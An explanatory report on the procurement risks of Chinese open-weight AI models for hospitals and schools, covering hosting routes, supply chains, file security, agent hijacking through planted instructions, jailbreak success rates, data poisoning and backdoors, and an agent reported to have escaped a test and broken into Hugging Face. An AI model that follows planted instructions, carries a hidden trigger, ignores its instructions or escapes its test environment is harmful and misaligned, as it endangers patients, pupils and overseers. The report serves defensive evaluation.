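# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models in Hospitals and Schools: The Procurement Risks

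## What is an open-weight model, and why would a hospital or school use a Chinese one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its files so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In late 2026, many of the most widely used ones come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These models can draft letters, summarise records, translate, answer questions and write software, and they are usually free to download. A hospital that wants help with discharge summaries, or a school that wants a reading tutor, can use a Chinese model without opening an account with a Chinese company, and sometimes without knowing it is using one.

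Governments have argued about Chinese network equipment for years, and about DeepSeek's app since early 2025. Downloaded model files pose a different problem because the buyer keeps its data on its own systems but still gets whatever the developer trained into the model.

### Weights, training and running a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Computing the probabilities mostly involves multiplying by a very large collection of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion of them, according to its release note (DeepSeek, 2026).

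Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The developer feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Running the finished model is called inference. It does not change the weights, so a nurse who pastes in a patient's notes teaches the model nothing. The notes may still be stored in a log on the server, so it matters whose server it is.

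Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on a smaller collection of text, such as a few thousand discharge letters in the hospital's house style. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. The resulting model is a derivative of the base model.

Compression (technically, quantisation) lets a model run on cheaper machines by storing each weight less precisely. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 has 671 billion weights, which fill about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. Thomas, in *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation*, gives 1,350 and 413 gigabytes for models of this size once working memory is included. Even at 4 bits,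 a model this large needs a server with eight data-centre processors, whereas a model with 32 billion weights runs at 4 bits on one consumer graphics card. Compression can change a model's answers, and published test scores almost always describe the uncompressed model, so a clinic that runs a compressed copy needs to test that copy.

DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, a website where developers share and download models. The page provides the weight files, a description called a model card, commands for running the model with common software, and the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. It does not include the training data, which developers usually leave out. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people think "open source" AI should include the data and the training code, but few developers release both. A buyer can therefore run the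 model, change it and measure how it behaves, but cannot inspect the training data or repeat the training to check whether it produces the same weights.

### Three routes to the same model

Public discussion often runs together three arrangements that share a model's name and little else.

| Route | Who receives the text | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese app or website | The developer | The developer | The developer, or a government that blocks the app |
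| Hosted service, reached through the buyer's own software | The developer or cloud company that runs it | The same company | The same company, or a government that blocks it |
| Self-hosted weights | The buyer and any contractor that runs its machines | The buyer or its contractor | The buyer or its contractor |

South Korea's data protection authority found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent data on about 1.5 million users of its app, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China, including a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Thomas, who recounts the finding, notes that nearly all government measures up to August 2026 were aimed at the app and the hosted service. A model on a hospital's own server, by contrast, can run without a network connection.

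Running its own copy of an open-weight model also lets a hospital control when the model changes. This advantage gets less attention, but it matters in medicine, where staff may spend months checking a tool before they rely on it. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and that from 14 September its service would send all V4-Pro requests to the newer V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek says the new model is better, and it may well be, but a hospital that had validated V4-Pro through the hosted service would have been using a model it had never tested. The change would not have affected a hospital running its own copy of the V4-Pro weights.

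A hosted service need not be in China. According to a headline carried by the business outlet 第一财经 in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock cloud service had added GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. Text sent to the model through Bedrock goes to Amazon, and the Chinese developer need not see it. The exposure from using "a Chinese model in the cloud" therefore depends on which company runs the servers, and a buyer has to ask.

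Legal concerns about Chinese models usually centre on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Scholars disagree about how much the text itself matters. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that the articles are less sweeping than their reputation, and that the weak limits on Chinese state power in general deserve more concern than this statute. Donald Clarke of George Washington University, answering a legal opinion prepared for Huawei, argued that a narrow reading of the statutes gives little comfort, because a company could hardly refuse a determined request whatever the law said. On either view, a buyer should assume that a Chinese company can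 be made to hand over the data it holds. That data includes the prompts of people who use the company's app or hosted service, but nothing from a hospital that runs the weights itself. Even with self-hosting, the state might use the law to pressure the developer before it publishes a model.

### From the developer to the ward or classroom

The weights often pass through several organizations before they reach a public body. Alibaba published Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text. ByteDance fine-tuned it to write captions for videos and published the result as Tarsier2-Recap-7b, which Luong records as the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. The new name doesn't mention Alibaba or Qwen. DeepSeek did keep "Qwen" in the name of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, its derivative of another Qwen model. Keeping the original name is voluntary, however, and the next developer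 may drop it.

The remaining steps are hypothetical but ordinary. A software company in Ohio or Leeds downloads a derivative of this kind, fine-tunes it to describe recordings of physiotherapy sessions or science lessons, compresses it to save on hardware, gives it a product name and sells a subscription to a hospital or school district. The contract correctly names the software company, and the privacy review correctly records a data centre in the buyer's own country, but neither document mentions Alibaba.

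Licences do little to stop this. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences that cover many Chinese models require anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence text and attribution. A vendor that keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the answers doesn't pass on a copy, so this requirement doesn't apply. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 licence did require products to display the model's name, but according to Thomas this applied only above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, far more than most suppliers of school or hospital software have.

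In a 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described the same pattern, in which a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees spent seven months on the inquiry and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor coding tool). They concluded that Chinese models were already in wide use across the American economy but that much of the use was hard to track. The committees openly argue for government action, but the published record of derivatives supports them on this point.

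A model with an American or Korean name on its download page may also have begun as a Chinese one. Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, found that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of the year were reworked Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, and others were compressed or converted to suit a particular chip. In South Korea, 49.3% of the 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 22% in 2025. That figure comes from a Korean think tank and is reported in Ma (2026), *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper has an interest in the story but attributes the numbers to the Korean press. To find out where a model began,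 a buyer will have to ask the supplier for a model bill of materials, a record of the base model and everything done to it since.

### The main families in late 2026

Four families account for most of what a public buyer is likely to meet.

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence in September 2026 and updated it on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). An order now restricts US federal civilian agencies' purchases from the company and of its models, though Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, find it unclear how the order applies to fine-tuned versions.

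Qwen, Alibaba's model family, comes in the widest range of sizes. In early December, TechNode reported on a new release meant for local use (*Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). The name indicates that the model has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. By the arithmetic above, it takes up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which a school's IT department could manage. Alibaba's best model, the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen4-Max, came out in November only as a hosted service, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

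Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions since January 2025. The weights of *GLM-5.3* are open under Z.ai's own licence. Z.ai launched its successor, GLM-5.4, as a hosted service on 23 November and says it will release the weights after "necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

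The supply of open Chinese flagships is less assured than it was a year earlier. China's commerce ministry has also proposed requiring approval before anyone shares frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert read the draft as giving open-source technology automatic approval. Nobody can recall weights that a hospital has already downloaded, but the hospital may have no open successor to move to.

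Chinese open-weight models are widely used. Hugging Face published its latest survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. 凤凰网's summary, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), puts the number of Qwen derivatives above 170,000; Luong counted just over 100,000 at the end of 2025. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads by August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers' 15.8%. The 41% and 17.1% figures may not have been calculated the same way, but the Chinese share has clearly risen.

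Download counts establish that Chinese models are a normal starting point for developers, but they are a poor guide to what hospitals and schools use. Automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times, while an institution may download a model once and use it for years. The summer survey that 华尔街见闻 describes found that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. It also found that models with under a billion weights, which are far too small for most of the work discussed here, made up 83% of past downloads where the size was known.

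### DeepSeek in China's leading hospitals

The one careful count for health care covers only China. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May and June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. The first dated from 10 February 2025, less than four weeks after the release used as the review's starting point, and 37 were in place within a month of that.

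Hospitals described 37 of the 58 deployments as private, meaning that they ran the model themselves or on dedicated machines, and gave no details for the other 21. They used the model for medical decisions as well as paperwork. Thirty-five deployments were meant to help form diagnoses, 23 to recommend treatment or medication, 29 to help with clinical documentation, and 28 to manage appointments. Many did several of these things.

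By comparison, the hospitals seem to have done little checking. In 21 of the 58 disclosures, the hospital clearly said it had assessed the model before using it. Hospitals gave results in 13 disclosures and explained their testing methods in none. More than half the disclosures did not state which version of DeepSeek was running. The review also covered 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases. Thirteen of these reported inappropriate recommendations as a risk, compared with one of the hospital disclosures. None of the studies examined a model as a hospital had deployed it.

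Hospitals use public announcements to advertise, so some may have tested more than they disclosed, and the review is now well over a year old. British and American buyers can also learn little from practice at elite Chinese hospitals about what their own regulators would accept. But that practice does show that large hospitals can install such a model in weeks, and that they can install it faster than they evaluate it when the software is free and the data stays in the building. Chinese developers have since begun to serve this market directly. In November 2026, Ant Group's Bailing team released an open medical model, LingSante-3.1-flash, according to a news brief in 第一财经's *AI进化速递* (2026).

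### Why choose one

Most accounts list price first. According to 凤凰网's report on the autumn Hugging Face survey, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and leading open models are two to five months behind closed ones of similar performance. That lag hardly matters for summarising a letter or drafting a quiz. DeepSeek charges even less for V4.1-Flash, at $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026).

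Those prices are for hosted services, and to get them from the developer, a hospital has to send the developer its text. For self-hosting, Thomas estimates that renting a server with eight data-centre processors costs about $11,680 a month, before staff time. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, the same money would buy roughly 19 billion tokens of output, more than any single hospital department could plausibly use. The two most common arguments for Chinese open weights, that they are cheap and that they keep data in-house, therefore apply largely to different ways of running the models. Both apply at once mainly for smaller models that run on a single workstation.

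Control of data is the stronger reason for a public body. Companies that sell closed models do not publish the weights, so an institution that won't let patient or pupil records leave its own machines has to use an open model. Hugging Face also turned to an open model in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial hosted models, but safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code and stolen credentials. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead, which kept the material in-house. A hospital's security team could easily need to do the same.

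Hospitals and schools can also adapt open-weight models to their own needs. A children's hospital can fine-tune a model on its own terminology, and a school system can fine-tune one for a minority language that commercial products handle badly. Either can then keep the tested version unchanged for as long as it likes. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that when DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out, users valued them less for top performance than for being free to modify, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. American and European developers publish open models too, so this is an argument for open weights in general, and it favours Chinese models only where they do the particular job better or at lower cost.

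The same freedom also creates work for the buyer. The provider of a hosted service patches the servers and shares some legal responsibility for security. Thomas notes that under British data protection law, an organisation that runs the weights itself carries that responsibility alone. If it connects the model to its document stores, the model also inherits every weakness in their access controls.

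## Which risks remain when the model runs on the buyer's own servers?

The main argument for self-hosting is that the developer never sees the buyer's text. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026), an article for the American think tank Atlantic Council, states that "open models running on hardware the user owns do not send anything anywhere."

This is correct about the weights themselves, because computing with them does not open a network connection. Self-hosting therefore removes the risks of data being sent to China and of remote shut-off. Ferrari adds a benefit unrelated to China. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it, and OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A court can still order a hospital that hosts its own model to produce its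 logs, but the order would at least go to the hospital.

Ferrari lists censorship, security weaknesses and tampering among the risks that remain when a buyer self-hosts a model. The claim about data holds only if the buyer's machine has no connection to outside networks, nobody updates it remotely, the downloaded files contain only what they should, and the software that runs them is sound.

### Connections and updates

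A model only produces text, so the software around it determines whether data leaves the buyer's network. The serving software, which loads the weights and passes requests to the model, may report usage statistics or download missing files. A supplier may have a remote login for maintenance. If the buyer connects the model to an email account or a web browser, the model's output can make that software send data out.

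A hospital can check whether the model sends data out without having to trust anyone in China. Its network staff can block outgoing traffic from the machine, run the assistant for a few weeks, and read the firewall's list of blocked connections. If the assistant works normally and the list is empty or staff can explain every entry, the claim that no data leaves holds for that installation.

A hospital that kept its own copy of V4-Pro in September 2026 received no remote updates, so it avoided DeepSeek's forced move to a newer model but also kept every weakness in V4-Pro. One of these weaknesses was already public. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on V4-Pro without any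 change.

The developer of a hosted model can respond to such a discovery by retraining the model or adding a filter, and every customer gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only fix the next release, so the hospital has to download that release and repeat its clinical checks, or keep using a model with a known flaw. The MIT licence provides the files "as is", so unless a supplier's contract requires it, nobody has to fix the flaw or warn the hospital about it.

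### Files and serving software

Loading a model file can be risky even before anyone uses the model. Older files often use pickle, a format of the Python programming language that can contain commands, which a computer may run while loading the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the serving software will run if the operator allows it.

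By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to an April 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The article uses the figure in a warning about Chinese base models, but the count covers the whole platform, and a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious. The figure is a good reason to scan downloads from any country.

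Small clinics and schools are most likely to run compressed copies of a model, and these need particular care. Developers usually publish full-size weights and leave others to compress them, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, in about 180,000 repositories. Users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety, but no general system proves that a repackaged file matches the original. Fogel and colleagues also showed that a person who repackages a model can make it misbehave by altering only its chat template, a small program that formats each conversation, and that Hugging Face's automated scans missed the change.

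The software that runs the model has ordinary security flaws too. In 2024, researchers disclosed one in llama-cpp-python, a package for running compressed models, that could let a malicious model file run code on the user's machine. A buyer can fix such a flaw by updating the package, if someone is responsible for doing so. A machine with no internet connection doesn't update itself, and IT staff may go years without updating it because it seems safe.

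These file and software risks come from how people distribute open models, so they apply to American models too. Thomas found no documented case, up to August 2026, of anyone tampering with a major Chinese developer's official weights. He also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners that organisations should treat outside model weights as untrusted code by scanning them, running them in isolation and verifying them cryptographically.

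A buyer usually verifies a file by computing its checksum, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the hospital has the file DeepSeek released, but not how DeepSeek trained the model or whether the weights contain hidden behaviour. A buyer that needs a compressed copy is safest downloading the official weights and compressing them itself.

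### Agent hijacking

A model becomes an agent when the buyer's software lets it act, for instance by searching files, sending email or updating a database. Agent hijacking works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of tokens. If someone plants an instruction in a document, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. An attacker who can get text to the model can do this without access to the hospital's network.

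The most useful recent test is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, much as a large hospital might. It gave the model tools in a simulated office and placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. Each attack was designed to make the model carry out one of four malicious tasks. For every model it tested, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on another set.

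None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks against each model, but only for one malicious task and one way of delivering it. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as closed American ones. The American models ran with their developers' additional safeguards, while the Chinese models ran without any because a self-hosted copy would come without them. The comparison fairly reflects what a buyer gets by default, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the models themselves.

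A score of zero against known attacks also doesn't show that a model will resist new ones. In an earlier study of its testing methods, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks that had worked on its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once testers wrote new attacks for it. The zero score also may not hold for GLM-5.3, which has since replaced GLM-5.2. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A buyer should therefore not rely on a written instruction such as "never change a medication entry" to protect its records, even when nobody is attacking.

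CAISI has published less about the security of the other leading Chinese models. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost, placing the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but gave no hijacking or jailbreak results. The July study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested how well Moonshot's model could attack computer systems, not how well it resists attack. The GLM-5.2 assessment also tested DeepSeek V4 and the older Kimi K2.6 for comparison, and both appeared easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

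### How much of this comes from China?

Much of the concern about hijacking of Chinese models goes back to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results apply to self-hosting.

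Thomas gives the rates behind that ratio:

| Malicious task | DeepSeek agents | US frontier models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steal login credentials | 37% | 4% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% |
| Download malware | 49% | 4% |

The DeepSeek rates average about 45% and the American ones just under 4%, which gives a ratio of 12. For a hospital choosing between those models in 2025, this was a good reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to email.

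CAISI's result is much weaker evidence that the Chinese origin was the cause. The headline ratio compared an open Chinese model with closed American ones, so the models differed in openness as well as origin. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which roughly controls for openness. Attacks got it to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, the same rate as the Chinese model. One model and one task cannot settle whether origin matters, but they do rule out the simple reading that only Chinese models are vulnerable to hijacking.

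Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* goes further and argues that the evaluation found no malicious behaviour, only the results of a smaller budget for safety training. It also objects, reasonably, that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. But a hospital's exposure does not depend on the developer's motives. If an agent emails patient records to a stranger, it matters little to the patients whether DeepSeek intended the weakness or could not afford to fix it.

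The evaluation also had a political setting. NIST's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests could not establish that for foreign AI in general. The measurements are still useful, and CAISI's later, more favourable results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it was not simply producing the answers the Commerce Department wanted.

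Other evidence shows that the problem is widespread. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. The contest's research paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta alongside ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI reports that, in separate work, CAISI combined a hijacking attack with ordinary software flaws to bypass the protections of one of OpenAI's agent products about 50% of the time.

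The models in the contest also differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A buyer therefore has good reason to compare the specific models on its shortlist, including the American open ones, rather than rely on country of origin. The comparison should use attacks written for the most robust of those models.

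### Refusals that users can get around

Hijacking turns an agent against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets the model to do something its developer trained it not to do. In the latest DeepSeek results, Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, including requests about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they used jailbreaks that needed little skill, between 98% and 100% of the requests succeeded. They tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. A self-hosted copy has the same trained refusals but lacks any filter the company might add to that service.

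The 2025 evaluation had produced similar results. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

GLM-5.2 did better here as well, though unevenly. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, such as developing attack software, and it refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

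These results give a hospital little reason to worry about staff use, since staff are unlikely to ask the discharge-letter tool for help with a cyberattack. Schools should be more concerned, because some pupils will try to get around an AI tutor's refusals and share whatever works. But CAISI and FAR.AI tested requests about cyberattacks, weapons and terrorism, not sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, which are more likely problems in a classroom. A school would have to test for those problems separately, because a model that reliably refuses harmful biology requests may not handle them well.

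Buyers can also add a separate filter, which self-hosted models lack, to check each question before it reaches the model and each answer before a pupil sees it. The school can update the filter without changing the model, which partly makes up for the lack of patches. But the school must then run and test another piece of software, and a pupil can avoid the filter by downloading the weights at home.

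### Worked example: an assistant for referral letters

Suppose a hospital uses a self-hosted model to process referral letters from family doctors. It reads each letter, finds the patient's record, summarises the problem and suggests how urgent it is. In the first version, the model can also update the record and send email, so no clerk is needed to file the details or acknowledge the referral.

The letters come from outside the hospital, so it cannot assume they are all genuine. An attacker might take over a doctor's email account or slip text into a document that a patient uploads. If the planted text hijacks the assistant, the attacker can use whatever permissions the hospital has given the assistant.

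| Outbound access | Permission to change records | What a successful attack could do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Send patient records to the attacker, send phishing emails from a hospital address, and enter false information in records |
| No | Yes | Enter false information, such as removing an allergy or lowering a referral's urgency |
| Yes | No | Send out any record the assistant can read, and send phishing emails |
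| No | No | Give the clerk a misleading summary or urgency rating |

In the last version, a clerk reads the original letter beside the summary and enters the details. The attack may still work on the model, but the clerk has a chance to notice it. That protection weakens if the clerk handles two hundred letters a day and has stopped reading the originals, so the hospital would need to check a sample of those letters.

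Choosing a more robust model helps less than the test results might suggest, because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile letter has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n letters succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using the 2025 phishing rates as a rough guide, three letters would give an attacker an 86% chance against the DeepSeek agent (p = 0.48), and 50 letters would give a 78% chance against the American frontier models (p = 0.03). Real attempts are not independent, since a letter that fails once will probably fail again, but the attacker can reword it. A more robust model gives the hospital more time in which it might notice the attack. Removing a permission prevents the agent from taking the actions it allowed, even if a letter succeeds.

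Even if the assistant's own machine is offline, it can send data out indirectly if it can write to a record and another system automatically emails parts of that record to the patient or the family doctor. The network diagram may not show this route. The hospital also has to decide how much the assistant can read. Limiting it to the record named in the letter exposes only that patient's data, rather than the whole database. The hospital sets all of these limits in its own software, and would need them just as much with an American model.

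### Criminals can use the same weights

Many alarming reports about Chinese open models concern what criminals might do with them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network had no active defenders, but the testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had initial access. Some clinics and school districts would fit that description.

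Chinese open-weight models are quickly getting better at hacking. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly equal to Anthropic's February model Opus 4.6 on narrowly defined hacking tasks. By October, Irregular had recorded GLM-5.3 completing three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models as an agent at roughly half the running cost, and that security researchers worried about cheaper, more automated attacks.

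Criminals can download Chinese open-weight models whatever a hospital buys, so a hospital that buys only American software will face the same attackers and still needs to patch its systems, separate its networks and protect its passwords. Attacks can also come from closed American models. According to an Atlantic Council article opposing a ban on Chinese models, preliminary accounts indicate that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

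A model's hacking ability becomes a concern for the buyer if the buyer lets its agent run commands. An attacker who hijacks such an agent gets a capable hacking tool already inside the network, where the hospital's firewall may treat it as a trusted machine. The referral assistant doesn't need to run commands, so the hospital can withhold that permission.

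## Could a backdoor or poisoned data be hidden in the weights?

Yes. Researchers have built many models that behave normally until a chosen word or phrase appears and then do something harmful. But as of early December 2026, no public source confirms that the Chinese state or a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a released model.

### How a model learns a hidden behaviour

A language model learns from its training text what usually comes next in each context. It continues a French sentence in French and follows a list of ingredients with cooking instructions. Training strengthens any association that helps predict the next token, whether or not the association is useful to anyone. If several hundred training documents contain the same odd string of characters followed by nonsense, the model learns to write nonsense after that string. The rest of its behaviour barely changes, so a test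 that never includes the string will not reveal the problem.

A backdoor is a behaviour of this kind that someone planted on purpose, and the string is its trigger. One way to plant it is data poisoning, or placing chosen text in the training data. A developer can also train the behaviour in directly, and anyone who has the finished weights can add it later. Poisoned data does not always create a backdoor. A model trained on enough invented articles claiming that a drug is safe in pregnancy may repeat the claim to everyone who asks, without a trigger.

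Many faults that look planted are accidental. Some are ordinary defects. For example, a referral assistant might misread doses whenever a letter uses an old abbreviation, because its training data included few such letters. Others are learned biases, which are unintended leanings that a model picks up from its training text. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes models that write long, scientific-sounding justifications for vaccine scepticism and alternative cancer treatments, which they absorbed from ordinary text. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, which could be a learned bias or deliberate tampering.

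A buyer can seldom tell a backdoor from an accidental defect or bias by looking at the model, because weights do not record anyone's intentions. The difference still matters for testing, since staff tend to find defects and biases if they try the model on enough realistic cases. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no ordinary test case contains.

### Who could plant one

Public debate mostly concerns whether the Chinese developer, or the Chinese state acting through it, could plant a backdoor or poison the training data. Outsiders could also do this, some without any access to the company.

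| Who | What they would need | Which models they threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | The control over training that it already has, and staff who keep quiet | Its own models, in any country |
| A state that compels the developer | Power over the company, and secrecy | Models from any developer within that state's reach |
| Someone who publishes a tampered derivative | A copy of the weights, some computing power, and users who download the result | Any open-weight model, including American and European ones |
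| Someone who seeds the public web | Text in places where developers collect training data | Any model trained on web text, open or closed |

A developer could easily plant a backdoor in its own model, but would find it harder to keep the secret among staff who may later join a competitor. A state that wanted a backdoor would use the company's skill to build it. The secrecy duty in China's National Intelligence Law would discourage employees from warning anyone. Because the limits on Chinese state power are weak, the risk of a state-ordered backdoor is more serious with a Chinese company than with one that could realistically fight the order in court.

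The risks from tampered copies and poisoned web text depend little on where the developer is based. A hospital that uses an American open-weight model faces both. Using a closed American model avoids tampered copies, because outsiders cannot republish the weights, but the model could still be poisoned because its supplier trains on the public web.

### How much poisoned text it takes

Developers collect training text from websites, including some that anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset.

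Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

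The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded writing, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

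The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. In one fine-tuning test, Meta's Llama 3.1 learned to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers got a similar result with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the company's fine-tuning service.

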